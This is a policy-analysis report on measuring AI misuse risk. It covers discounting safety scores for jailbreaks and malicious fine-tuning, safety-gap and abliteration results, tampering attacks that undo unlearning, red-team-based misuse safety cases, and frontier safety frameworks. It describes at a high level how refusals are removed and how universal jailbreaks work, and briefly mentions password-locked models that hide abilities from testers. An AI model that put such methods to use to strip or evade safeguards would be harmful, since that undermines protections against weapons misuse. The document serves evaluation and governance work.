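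A constant is practical because it is available on the day a model comes out, it applies equally to every developer, and nobody can lobby for a better one by funding a favourable test. It also introduces little error when d is very small. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, all five open-weight models kept between 3% and about 4% of their starting safety after malicious fine-tuning. With d that low, R is almost equal to C, and it hardly matters whether the true value is 0.03 or 0.04. A constant is therefore reasonable for open-weight models facing people who will fine-tune them, and hardest to justify for closed models, whose resistance to jailbreaks varies so much.

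A closed model may also not stay closed, since a company can publish the weights of an older model or a thief can steal them. An assessor could allow for a leak by calculating R once for the service and once for the weights alone, and stating how likely a leak is. If model A had a 5% chance of leaking and all attackers fine-tuned it after a leak, its expected R would be 0.95 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.27. The assessor should still report the 0.76 separately, because the average is only slightly above the 0.24 for jailbreaks alone and a government preparing for a leak needs to know how bad it would be.

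### Counting the same weakness twice

The derivation of d starts from a safety score measured without attacks, but many published scores already include some attacks. For example, the Artificial Analysis safety index combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. Applying d to such a score would penalise the model twice for part of the same weakness.

The size of the error depends on how much of the score comes from attacks. Model A has a plain score of 0.95 and a score of 0.70 under jailbreaking. Its residual safety with the 80/20 mix of attackers is 0.57, and d = 0.6 gives that result when it multiplies the plain score. The same d gives the following results with blended scores:

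| Share of the score that comes from jailbreak tests | Blended S | Safety after a discount of 0.6 | Correct d for this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| One fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| One half | 0.825 | 0.495 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

If jailbreak tests make up a fifth of the score, the error is 0.03, which is smaller than the likely error in d. If they make up the whole score, the assessor credits model A with 0.42 instead of 0.57, and its R rises from 0.34 to 0.46. Recalculating d for the score in use, as in the last column, corrects the error. An assessor who doesn't know the formula behind a published score can't do this, and would do better to start from the plain results.

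Concordia AI's platform also tests models with known jailbreaks, so the same question arises if those results enter the safety score. Some further discount could still be fair, because these tests measure how a model copes with attacks that its developer has had time to study, whereas an attacker can look for new ones. The tests also don't change the model's weights, so a discount for fine-tuning doesn't count anything twice.

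A risk index can also count a model's ignorance twice. A model that knows little about a subject gets a low capability score, and its harmless failures to answer may also raise its safety score. Discounting that part of S for lost refusals would be a mistake. In the earlier example of two models that both scored 0.90, removing every refusal lowered one model's score to 0 and the less knowledgeable model's score to 0.80, so their discount factors are 0 and 0.89. Ideally, the safety score in a risk index would cover only requests that the model can answer, and C would account for the rest.

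### Less reward for better safety

A discount reduces what a developer gains from a better safety score. Raising S by 0.05 lowers R by 0.05 × C × d. For model A, raising S from 0.95 to 1 lowers R by 0.04 without a discount, by 0.024 at d = 0.6 and by only 0.002 at d = 0.05. A company that cares about its ranking might then reasonably stop trying to improve its safety score.

The discount gives a smaller reward for extra safety, which is fair if that safety disappears as soon as someone attacks the model. It also gives the developer a reason to think about which abilities to build, as well as which requests to refuse. With no discount (d = 1), raising model A's dangerous capability by 0.1 would raise its R by just 0.005, because the index counts nearly all the new ability as blocked by refusals. At d = 0.6, the same increase would raise R by 0.043.

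A more serious problem is that a fixed d rewards the wrong kind of safety work. Suppose model A's developer adds an output filter that raises S_J from 0.70 to 0.90. The plain score stays at 0.95 because the model already refused nearly all plainly worded requests. With the 80/20 mix, true residual safety rises from 0.57 to 0.73, and R should fall from 0.344 to 0.216, but R doesn't change if d is fixed at 0.6. Another developer could train a model to refuse more of the plainly worded requests in benchmarks, raise S by ten points and receive full credit, even if jailbreaks still worked just as often.

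This matters because easy improvements seem to be available. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found in the leading models belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence exists. Alongside its leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that developers already use in their products. A company that adopted all of them could make its models much harder to jailbreak, but an index with a fixed discount would not raise its score.

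An index could solve this by giving untested developers a low default d and letting them earn a higher one through independent attack tests. This would give developers a reason to submit to testing, but the default would need to be low enough that a company with weak safeguards could not score higher by avoiding the test. With a default of 0.6, a developer whose model keeps only 30% of its safety under attack would score higher by staying untested.

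The undiscounted score is still useful to a company that hosts an open-weight model itself. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, told TechCrunch that such a company wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. The company isn't trying to remove the model's refusals, so a discount for malicious fine-tuning is mostly irrelevant to its own product. It should still allow for any safety lost through its own training, which can be substantial, as the 0.72 for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on Alpaca shows.

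### How precise a risk index can be

An index that gives model A a risk of 0.344 looks more precise than its inputs justify. If the assessor thinks d is probably between 0.5 and 0.8, then model A's R is probably between 0.19 and 0.42, and model B's between 0.22 and 0.33. The range for d includes 0.73, where the two models' risks are equal, so the assessor doesn't know which model is riskier.

Errors in d are likely to affect model A's R more than errors in S. An error of 0.04 in S, about the standard error of a test with 100 requests, shifts R by 0.019 at d = 0.6. An error of 0.1 in d shifts it by 0.076, four times as much. Sending the model thousands more plain requests would reduce only the error in S, so the money would be better spent on finding out how the model responds to attacks.

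Small errors in d matter when a rule depends on the result. If a policy required extra safeguards for any model with R above 0.30, model A would need them at d = 0.65 but not at d = 0.66, and nobody can estimate d to within 0.01.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the definition of an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards broke in 1.4% of single attempts on Gray Swan's chemistry benchmark. If its plain safety score is close to 1, d is about 0.99 for one attempt and about 0.24 for an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at the same request. Real attempts aren't independent, so 0.24 could be well off, but Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The *International AI Safety Report* says skilled attackers succeed about half the time within 10 attempts, which would give a d of about 0.5. All three values are defensible, depending on how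 persistent the attacker is assumed to be.

Using S without a discount is equivalent to setting d to 1, which assumes that all the measured safety survives every attack. The evidence against that value is far stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative. For assessing misuse, a rough estimate of d, given with a range that reflects the uncertainty, is therefore better than no discount.

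An assessor can limit the false precision by giving the risk for several values of d and the point at which the ranking changes. For A and B, "A is riskier if less than 73% of measured safety survives" is more informative than two numbers given to three decimal places. Readers can then use their own estimate of how much safety survives attacks. If the assessor publishes only a single figure, readers can't see how the choice of d affected it.

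### The Center for AI Safety's index

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, publishes a risk index that has the same name but measures something else. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, describes the index as the average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. The description includes no discount and no multiplication by capability, which the organisation measures in separate text and vision indices.

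| Test in the Risk Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model's answers are to biology questions with possible harmful uses |
| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to jailbreaking |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Overconfidence on hard academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give false answers deliberately |
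| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model at the time, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both capability indices and ninth on the Risk Index. Reporting capability and risk separately shows that Gemini combined the greatest ability with middling safety, which multiplying the scores together would have hidden. But the Risk Index alone doesn't measure how much harm a model could do. A weak model that deceives people clumsily in a text game may rank as riskier than a much more capable one that deceives less often.

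Applying the same discount to every model in this index would change the scores but not the ranking. For example, a risk score of 33.6 is equivalent to a safety score of 0.664. Multiplying that by d = 0.6 lowers the safety score to 0.398 and raises the risk score to 60.2. In the formula that includes capability (C), a discount changes the order only because it gives C more influence on the result.

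A discount would also be hard to justify for the average as a whole. Loss of refusals matters a great deal for the virology questions, but an attacker has no obvious reason to make a model overconfident about academic questions, and an assessor can learn nothing about that test from a value of d taken from jailbreaking. A discount, if used here at all, should apply only to the individual tests that measure refusal.

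The index allows for attacks to a modest degree, since jailbreak resistance is one of its six parts. With equal weights, going from perfect resistance to none would raise a model's average by only 16.7 points. A model with the worst possible result on that test could still have a respectable overall score if it did well on the other five. That may be a fair balance for someone choosing a model for everyday use, but it gives far too little weight to the test that matters most to someone worried about a determined attacker.

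Gray Swan combines its results less, with 17 benchmarks in 9 risk areas and a separate report for each of 78 models. Readers have to decide how to combine them, but an assessor interested in chemical misuse can use the measured break rate in the formula in place of 1 − dS. The calculation then needs no discount for the kind of attack that the break rate measures. It still needs one for fine-tuning, because the break rate is measured on the released weights, which fine-tuning changes.

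## Testing the model after the attack instead of discounting its score

An assessor needs to discount a model's score only when nobody has measured how the model behaves after an attack. A developer can measure this before release by attacking its own model and testing the result. Some of these tests measure what the attacked model can do, and others measure how much effort the attack takes.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open-weight model

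Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. One only removed refusals, while the other also trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to do as well as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They also gave this attacker OpenAI's own best training methods.

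The researchers wanted to know whether the attacked gpt-oss model would reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High. They also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with open-weight models, so they ran DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 on the same biology tests.

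On a test of long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

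If an assessor measures capability on the released model, refusals lower the risk index's capability score C as well as raising its safety score S. The index then counts the same refusals twice, and both effects disappear when someone trains or tricks the model out of refusing.

The hacking results were different because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Specialist training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score stayed below o3's. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints, so that test could not have detected a small improvement. Repeated attempts would help an attacker more than the training did. The team estimates that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level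 challenges with 367 tries at each. Someone working offline could make that many tries, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked model had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues add that gpt-oss may contribute a little new biological capability but doesn't significantly advance what open-weight models can do. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so their comparison understates how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse, which strengthens their conclusion about added risk but leaves the worst case for the rivals unknown.

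The researchers acknowledge that judging each release only by the risk it adds can let small increases accumulate. If each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, even though no single release changes it much. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on risk.

### What the outside reviewers could check

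METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. METR (2025) reports making 17 recommendations and marking 6 of them as urgent. OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, but METR's table adds up to 8. METR considers 5 of the 6 urgent ones implemented and the other only partly addressed.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it sets thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them with METR. The thresholds matter because o3 was already close to High. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using. If the attacked gpt-oss is about as capable as a model that close to the threshold, outsiders can't tell how far below it gpt-oss was without knowing where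 the threshold is.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR didn't assess an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says these terms did not change its conclusions, although it removed a reference to an early draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

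The study is still much better evidence than a refusal score for the released model. But it covers a model from August 2025, and the researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### The gap between a model and its stripped copy

OpenAI's test required expert staff and specialist data. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) offer a less demanding test that anyone with the model's weights and enough hardware can run. Their software removes a model's safeguards, either by fine-tuning or by abliteration, and tests the model before and after.

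For each version of the model, they calculate

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The software records the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal doesn't hide the model's knowledge. Compliance is the share of requests the model answers from a new set of 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. The safety gap is the stripped copy's figure minus the original's. Since compliance is 1 − S, the calculation has the same form as the earlier risk index without a discount, except that the team measures both accuracy and compliance again after the attack.

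The biology results below are calculated from the team's published accuracy and compliance figures. Some gaps are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | Safety gap | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
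| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 | No result |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 | No result |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. The largest model in each family does have a wider gap than the smallest, but the gap doesn't grow steadily with size. It narrows between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight Llama models because the larger one already complied with 18% of the requests before the attack. For another 70-billion-weight version, which the team left out of its charts, the gap is only 0.34. In the Qwen family, much of the widening occurs because the larger models refused more requests before the attack.

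A small gap can therefore mean that a model resists stripping, or that it was never safe. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of almost zero because it answered three-quarters of the requests from the start. For an open-weight model, the score of the stripped copy is more useful than the gap. In the Llama family, this score rises with each step up in model size. Guessing alone scores 25% on WMDP, and the rise is steeper if accuracy counts only the share of the possible improvement over guessing. The scores after fine-tuning then go from 0.25 for the smallest Llama model to 0.64 for the largest.

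Nearly all of the change comes from compliance. In the Llama models, harmful fine-tuning and abliteration changed biology accuracy by no more than one percentage point. But multiple-choice accuracy can hide other damage. Fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-weight model's score for answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70, and the largest model's from 0.97 to 0.92. Abliteration lowered the 8-billion-weight model's score only to 0.92.

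The toolkit also tests whether fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by accident. Training the 8-billion-weight Llama model on 1,000 safe answers, many of them refusals, raised its compliance with biology requests from zero to 86%.

The method's main weakness is that multiplying the two parts may overstate the danger, because they come from different questions and the WMDP questions are themselves harmless. The team acknowledges this and says a better test would need expert answers to realistic dangerous requests, which nobody could safely publish. The results also cover only two model families, neither of which had safeguards meant to survive tampering.

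### Changing the weights to predict unseen jailbreaks

These methods test what happens to open-weight models when somebody modifies them. Changing the weights may also help a developer estimate how well a closed model would resist jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) borrow an idea from engineering, where builders test a structure under a heavier load than it will ever have to carry.

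Most of their experiments test unlearning, training that tries to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. They made 64 versions of Llama 3 8B using eight unlearning methods, all aimed at dangerous biology, and added one version released by another team. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the model's input and six tampering attacks, which change its weights or internal activations. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly for some of the methods.

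| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breaking) | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Without any unlearning, the model scored 70%, so tampering brought back most or all of the lost accuracy in the first three cases. Only TAR resisted tampering well, but its conversation score was 1.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

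The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack in 64 of the 65 models, so it gave a cautious estimate of what such attacks can recover. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a private attack as a harder test, and most of the team had no access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack in 60 of the 65 models. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer who fine-tunes a model and recovers little knowledge has some assurance that future jailbreaks won't recover much either.

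Other kinds of tampering gave a better idea of which models were weakest. Models that were weakened more by pruning, which disables some of the weights, or by fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to do worse against input attacks, including the private one. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict how much damage the worst input attack would do to each model. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. The share of the variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 59% to 69%, a useful improvement that still leaves nearly a third unexplained.

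The attacks also seem to exploit related weaknesses, since three underlying patterns account for 89% of the differences in their success. So a tester may learn more from a few very different attacks than from many similar ones.

The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent, because all of them come from Llama 3 8B and most are snapshots from eight training runs. The team repeated the work with nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, and fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than jailbreaks. But with so few models, the team found no clear evidence that tampering results predict which models jailbreaks will damage most.

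A cautious estimate can also be much too high. For representation rerouting, the best tampering attack gained 40 points, while the best input attack gained 2. A developer who used the tampering result to predict the effect of input attacks would greatly overestimate the danger from users who can only send prompts. Tampering also tests the model without the filters around a closed service, so it can't show whether those filters would stop a new jailbreak.

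### From red-team effort to expected harm

For a closed model, an assessor wants to know whether getting past the safeguards takes more effort than an attacker is willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example covers novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm and who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

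The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone misusing the model would need. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. Banning the testers' accounts would slow the search for weaknesses, so the developer instead tells them when a real user would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A separate team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

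The next step turns time into risk. If attackers make a attempts a year and each success causes D in damage, the expected damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the AI model and for one where it answers everything. Safeguards then stretch the second curve:

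p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q).

Here r is a number of answered requests, Q is how many requests a person makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards. A person with r answers has made the same progress with or without safeguards, but has taken longer with them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year make an attempt. Without safeguards, each makes one request a day. The red team finds that safeguards add two days per request, so 90 days of work now achieves what 30 days would have without them.

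| Time each person will spend | People | Chance of success without the AI model | With the model, no safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10 | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.35 | 4.10 | 0.60 |

The unprotected model adds 3.75 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.25. If each success causes $10 million in damage, safeguards reduce the added harm from $37.5 million to $2.5 million a year. Success is still possible with safeguards, but most people run out of patience before they get far enough.

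The model's effect also depends on how the jailbreaking effort is spread. Suppose it takes 60 days to find a universal jailbreak, after which every request works immediately. For someone who needs 30 answers, the total delay is the same as before. But people willing to spend 180 days now have 120 days of unrestricted use. If their chance of success is then 9%, the expected number of successes is 1.20, of which the model adds 0.85, more than three times as much as before. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, the others don't have to search for it, and the model adds nearly the full 3.75.

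An assessor can convert these results into discount factors. If the model refuses every plain request (S = 1), d is about 0.93, 0.77 and 0 in the three situations. A fixed discount would not reflect a change from one situation to the next, which can happen overnight.

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release and the developer to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, the risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. That result depends on attempts to cause harm taking a long time. The rule would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days, and the researchers leave that problem open.

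They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. For example, it assumes that people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. The estimates of p(t) are probably the weakest part, because they rest on expert judgment about events that have rarely or never happened. The model is still useful for showing which estimates matter. In the invented example, halving the number of attempts halves the added harm, while a published jailbreak multiplies it by 15.

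The method also helps interpret results from other tests. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs a few hundred dollars, a small fraction of the budget of up to $30,000 assumed for a novice. For an open-weight model, E(r) is close to zero once someone can download a copy with the safeguards removed, so the safety case has to rest on something else.

### Cost, access and comparability

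| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Comparing many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed discount | A safety score | Almost none | Easy, but hides differences in resistance |
| Safety gap | The weights | Moderate; eight high-end processors can handle about 300 billion weights | Easy with the same software |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | The weights, specialist data and expert staff | High | Fair only if every model gets the same effort |
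| Tampering as a forecast | The weights | Less computing than leading automated jailbreak searches | Untested across model families |
| Misuse safety case | The developer's service, a red team and threat experts | High, and continues after release | Hard, because each threat needs its own estimates |

The most informative tests are the hardest to repeat across many models. It wasn't practical for OpenAI to fine-tune each rival model as thoroughly as its own, so even its study doesn't give a fair ranking of worst cases. The Safety Gap Toolkit can produce such a ranking for open-weight models, but it only removes safeguards and doesn't add dangerous skills.

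The other obstacle is access, because outsiders can't change a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. An independent assessor might use a similar open-weight model as a stand-in. Attackers could do the same, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight models may help people find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. But outsiders rarely know how similar two models are, so results from a stand-in are weak evidence about the closed model.

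### Testers who try less hard than attackers

Testing a model after an attack shows the worst behaviour the testers managed to produce, which may not be the worst possible. OpenAI's researchers say they may have fallen short because their specialist data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with a downloaded model can spend years on it and use techniques that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests.

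Developers also have a reason not to test too thoroughly, because a bad result could delay a release. Under the safety case, the developer pays contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards, replaces those who do much worse than others, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Members of the public can also earn rewards for successful attacks. These measures improve the red team's incentives but not those of the managers who decide how long the test lasts and what counts as a pass. Publishing the pass mark before the test, as METR asked OpenAI to do, would help with that.

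A weak test can be more misleading than a crude discount, since readers tend to trust a measured figure. Suppose a model's dangerous capability after the best possible attack is 0.8, but a rushed team measures only 0.5. An assessor who uses the 0.5 will understate the risk by more than a third and may not realise it. One check is to hide a known ability in a model and see whether the testers can recover it. If they fail, their other negative results deserve little weight. Researchers have studied models of this kind, which reveal the hidden ability only when the prompt contains a password.

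Discounting the score doesn't avoid the problem, because an assessor who derives the discount factor d from a weak attack will set it too high. But the assessor can easily publish results for a lower d, whereas nobody can calculate from a test of the attacked model what a better attack would have found.

### When only a discount is practical

An outside assessor who wants to know how dangerous a closed model would be after a leak can't fine-tune it, so they have to assume how much of its safety would remain. An index may also have to assume this if it covers dozens of models, some on the day of their release, or includes older models that their developers have withdrawn. A model's size can also make testing difficult. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is more than nine times as large as the biggest model that the Safety Gap Toolkit can strip of its safeguards on eight processors.

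For open-weight models, d is easy to estimate. Every model of 7 billion weights or more that Dombrowski and colleagues abliterated answered at least 98% of the biology requests afterward, which puts d at 0.03 or less. An assessor can set d to zero and spend the money on measuring what the model can do without refusals. This may not require an attack, because copies with the refusals removed are often available online. The assessor can download and test one after checking that the removal didn't damage the model's abilities.

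For closed models, an assessor with a limited budget can start with a wide range for d and pay for attack tests only where the results would change a decision. In the earlier comparison, model A was riskier than model B if less than 73% of its measured safety survived. If a red team cut A's safety score in half, that would be enough to show A was riskier, assuming B kept at least half of its own score. A more precise figure for either model would add little.

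## What company frameworks and official rules say about removable safeguards

A company deciding whether to release a model must judge, as an outside assessor would, how much credit to give safeguards that someone can remove. Most leading developers set out their answer in a frontier safety policy, a voluntary set of rules for keeping the worst risks from their models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of such policies to METR's own work in 2023 and lists twelve companies that have published one.

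### Measuring capability without the safeguards

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, gives each new frontier model one of three ratings: critical, high, or moderate or lower. Meta usually bases the rating on a version from before it added safety mitigations. A high rating means that releasing the model "could substantially contribute" to a catastrophe such as the spread of biological weapons. In risk-index terms, the rating depends on the capability score C, and refusals can't improve the rating.

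Meta may also fine-tune a test copy so that it never refuses. Otherwise, refusals could hide what the model can do, as they did when OpenAI first tested gpt-oss on biology.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability, defining critical capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The company first checks whether a model has reached such a level, then adds safeguards and judges the remaining risk. It tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power for these checks, but its description of the checks doesn't mention using copies of the model that don't refuse requests. A model that refuses some of the questions could appear less capable than it is.

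Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its thresholds by what a system can do. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. The policy requires Anthropic to publish its capability results, but it doesn't require those results to come from tests with the safeguards off.

OpenAI's policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026, when the company published a second document matching its practices to European and Californian law (OpenAI, 2026), it described the framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. According to The Decoder, the 2025 version added reports on safeguards to the existing reports on capabilities, and OpenAI uses both to decide on a release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from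 capability tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### How strong the safeguards have to be

Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a high rating meant "Do not release". It now means "Deploy with mitigations", if Meta has shown that the mitigations reduce the risk to that of a moderate model. Meta relaxed the critical rating in the same way, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". But it also made both ratings easier to reach. The main standard used to be that a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now a substantial contribution is enough. More models should therefore be rated high-risk, but that rating alone no longer blocks a release, so much more depends on how well Meta tests its safeguards.

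Meta gives an example pass mark for BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could support biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time (S ≥ 0.80), and at least 40% of the time "against all adversarial attacks within a typical adversarial attack portfolio" (S_J ≥ 0.40). A model that only just passes both has a discount factor of 0.5.

The second mark is low. A jailbreak that works on 60% of requests would pass. If each attempt were independent, someone who needed 20 answers would get them in about 33 attempts, only a few more than with a jailbreak that just meets FAR.AI's standard for a universal one. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models or riskier releases.

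The wording suggests that the model must reach 40% against each attack separately. That is stricter than requiring an average of 40%, which a model could meet even if one attack defeated it completely.

Google DeepMind considers safeguards good enough when they bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level", but it sets no fixed score for this. A model that has reached a critical capability level also needs a safety case. The evidence may include tests in which the refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks "together imply that threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". Reviewers can also consider how many people will have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. This flexibility is useful because a fixed score can't account for such differences. However, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same results, and an outsider could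 not show that either had broken the rules.

Anthropic asks for "a strong case that these measures are difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Because of the words "reliably" and "sustainably", a single harmful answer wouldn't breach this standard, but a universal jailbreak that kept working for months would. This standard is sensible because someone working on a weapon needs many answers over a long period. For models that could help develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic wants the safeguards to hold even against teams with ample money and staff.

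However, these are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. The company expects to meet the jailbreak standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. It promises more firmly to keep its protections, including filters, red-teaming and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, at least as strong as they are now. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The current version commits it to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

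*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, similarly criticizes OpenAI's 2025 framework as vague. It argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so don't commit the company to much. Google DeepMind's "acceptable" and Anthropic's "strong case" are open to the same objection. Meta's example is easier to check, but a model can meet it and still be fairly easy to jailbreak.

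### When outsiders can change the weights

Meta is the most explicit about fine-tuning. It tests closed models against attackers who can only send prompts. For models with open weights, or that customers can fine-tune through a service, it also considers "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Before either kind of release, it trains a copy on specialist material to estimate the most the model could do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

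The same model can therefore get different ratings depending on how Meta plans to release it, and could pass as a closed service but fail as a download. In cybersecurity, for example, Meta tests the base model for internal use, adds tools for a release through its own service, and adds fine-tuning for open weights. If the model then solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category within ten tries, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and holds back that type of release until it has run harder tests. This adjusts the measure of capability for the type of release, much as separate discount factors for open and closed models adjust the measure of safety.

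It is less clear how Meta's 40% mark applies to an open-weight model, because the framework doesn't list the attacks in a typical portfolio. If those attacks include malicious fine-tuning, hardly any of the open-weight models in published tests would be likely to pass. Meta could then publish the weights of a high-risk model only after removing the dangerous knowledge, and its rule would come close to judging open models by capability alone (d = 0). If the portfolio contains only jailbreaks, a model could pass and then lose its refusals within a day of release. Meta promises to list and justify the attacks in each model's report, so outsiders should be able to find out which case applies.

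Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's weights "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". It gives this as a reason to protect the weights from theft, and recommends a security level for each critical capability. But it can accept weaker security if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It would still have to judge the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, allowing for the chance that someone deactivates the safeguards. It doesn't explain how to weigh the benefits against the risks, and its rules on misuse contain no separate test for customers who fine-tune a model.

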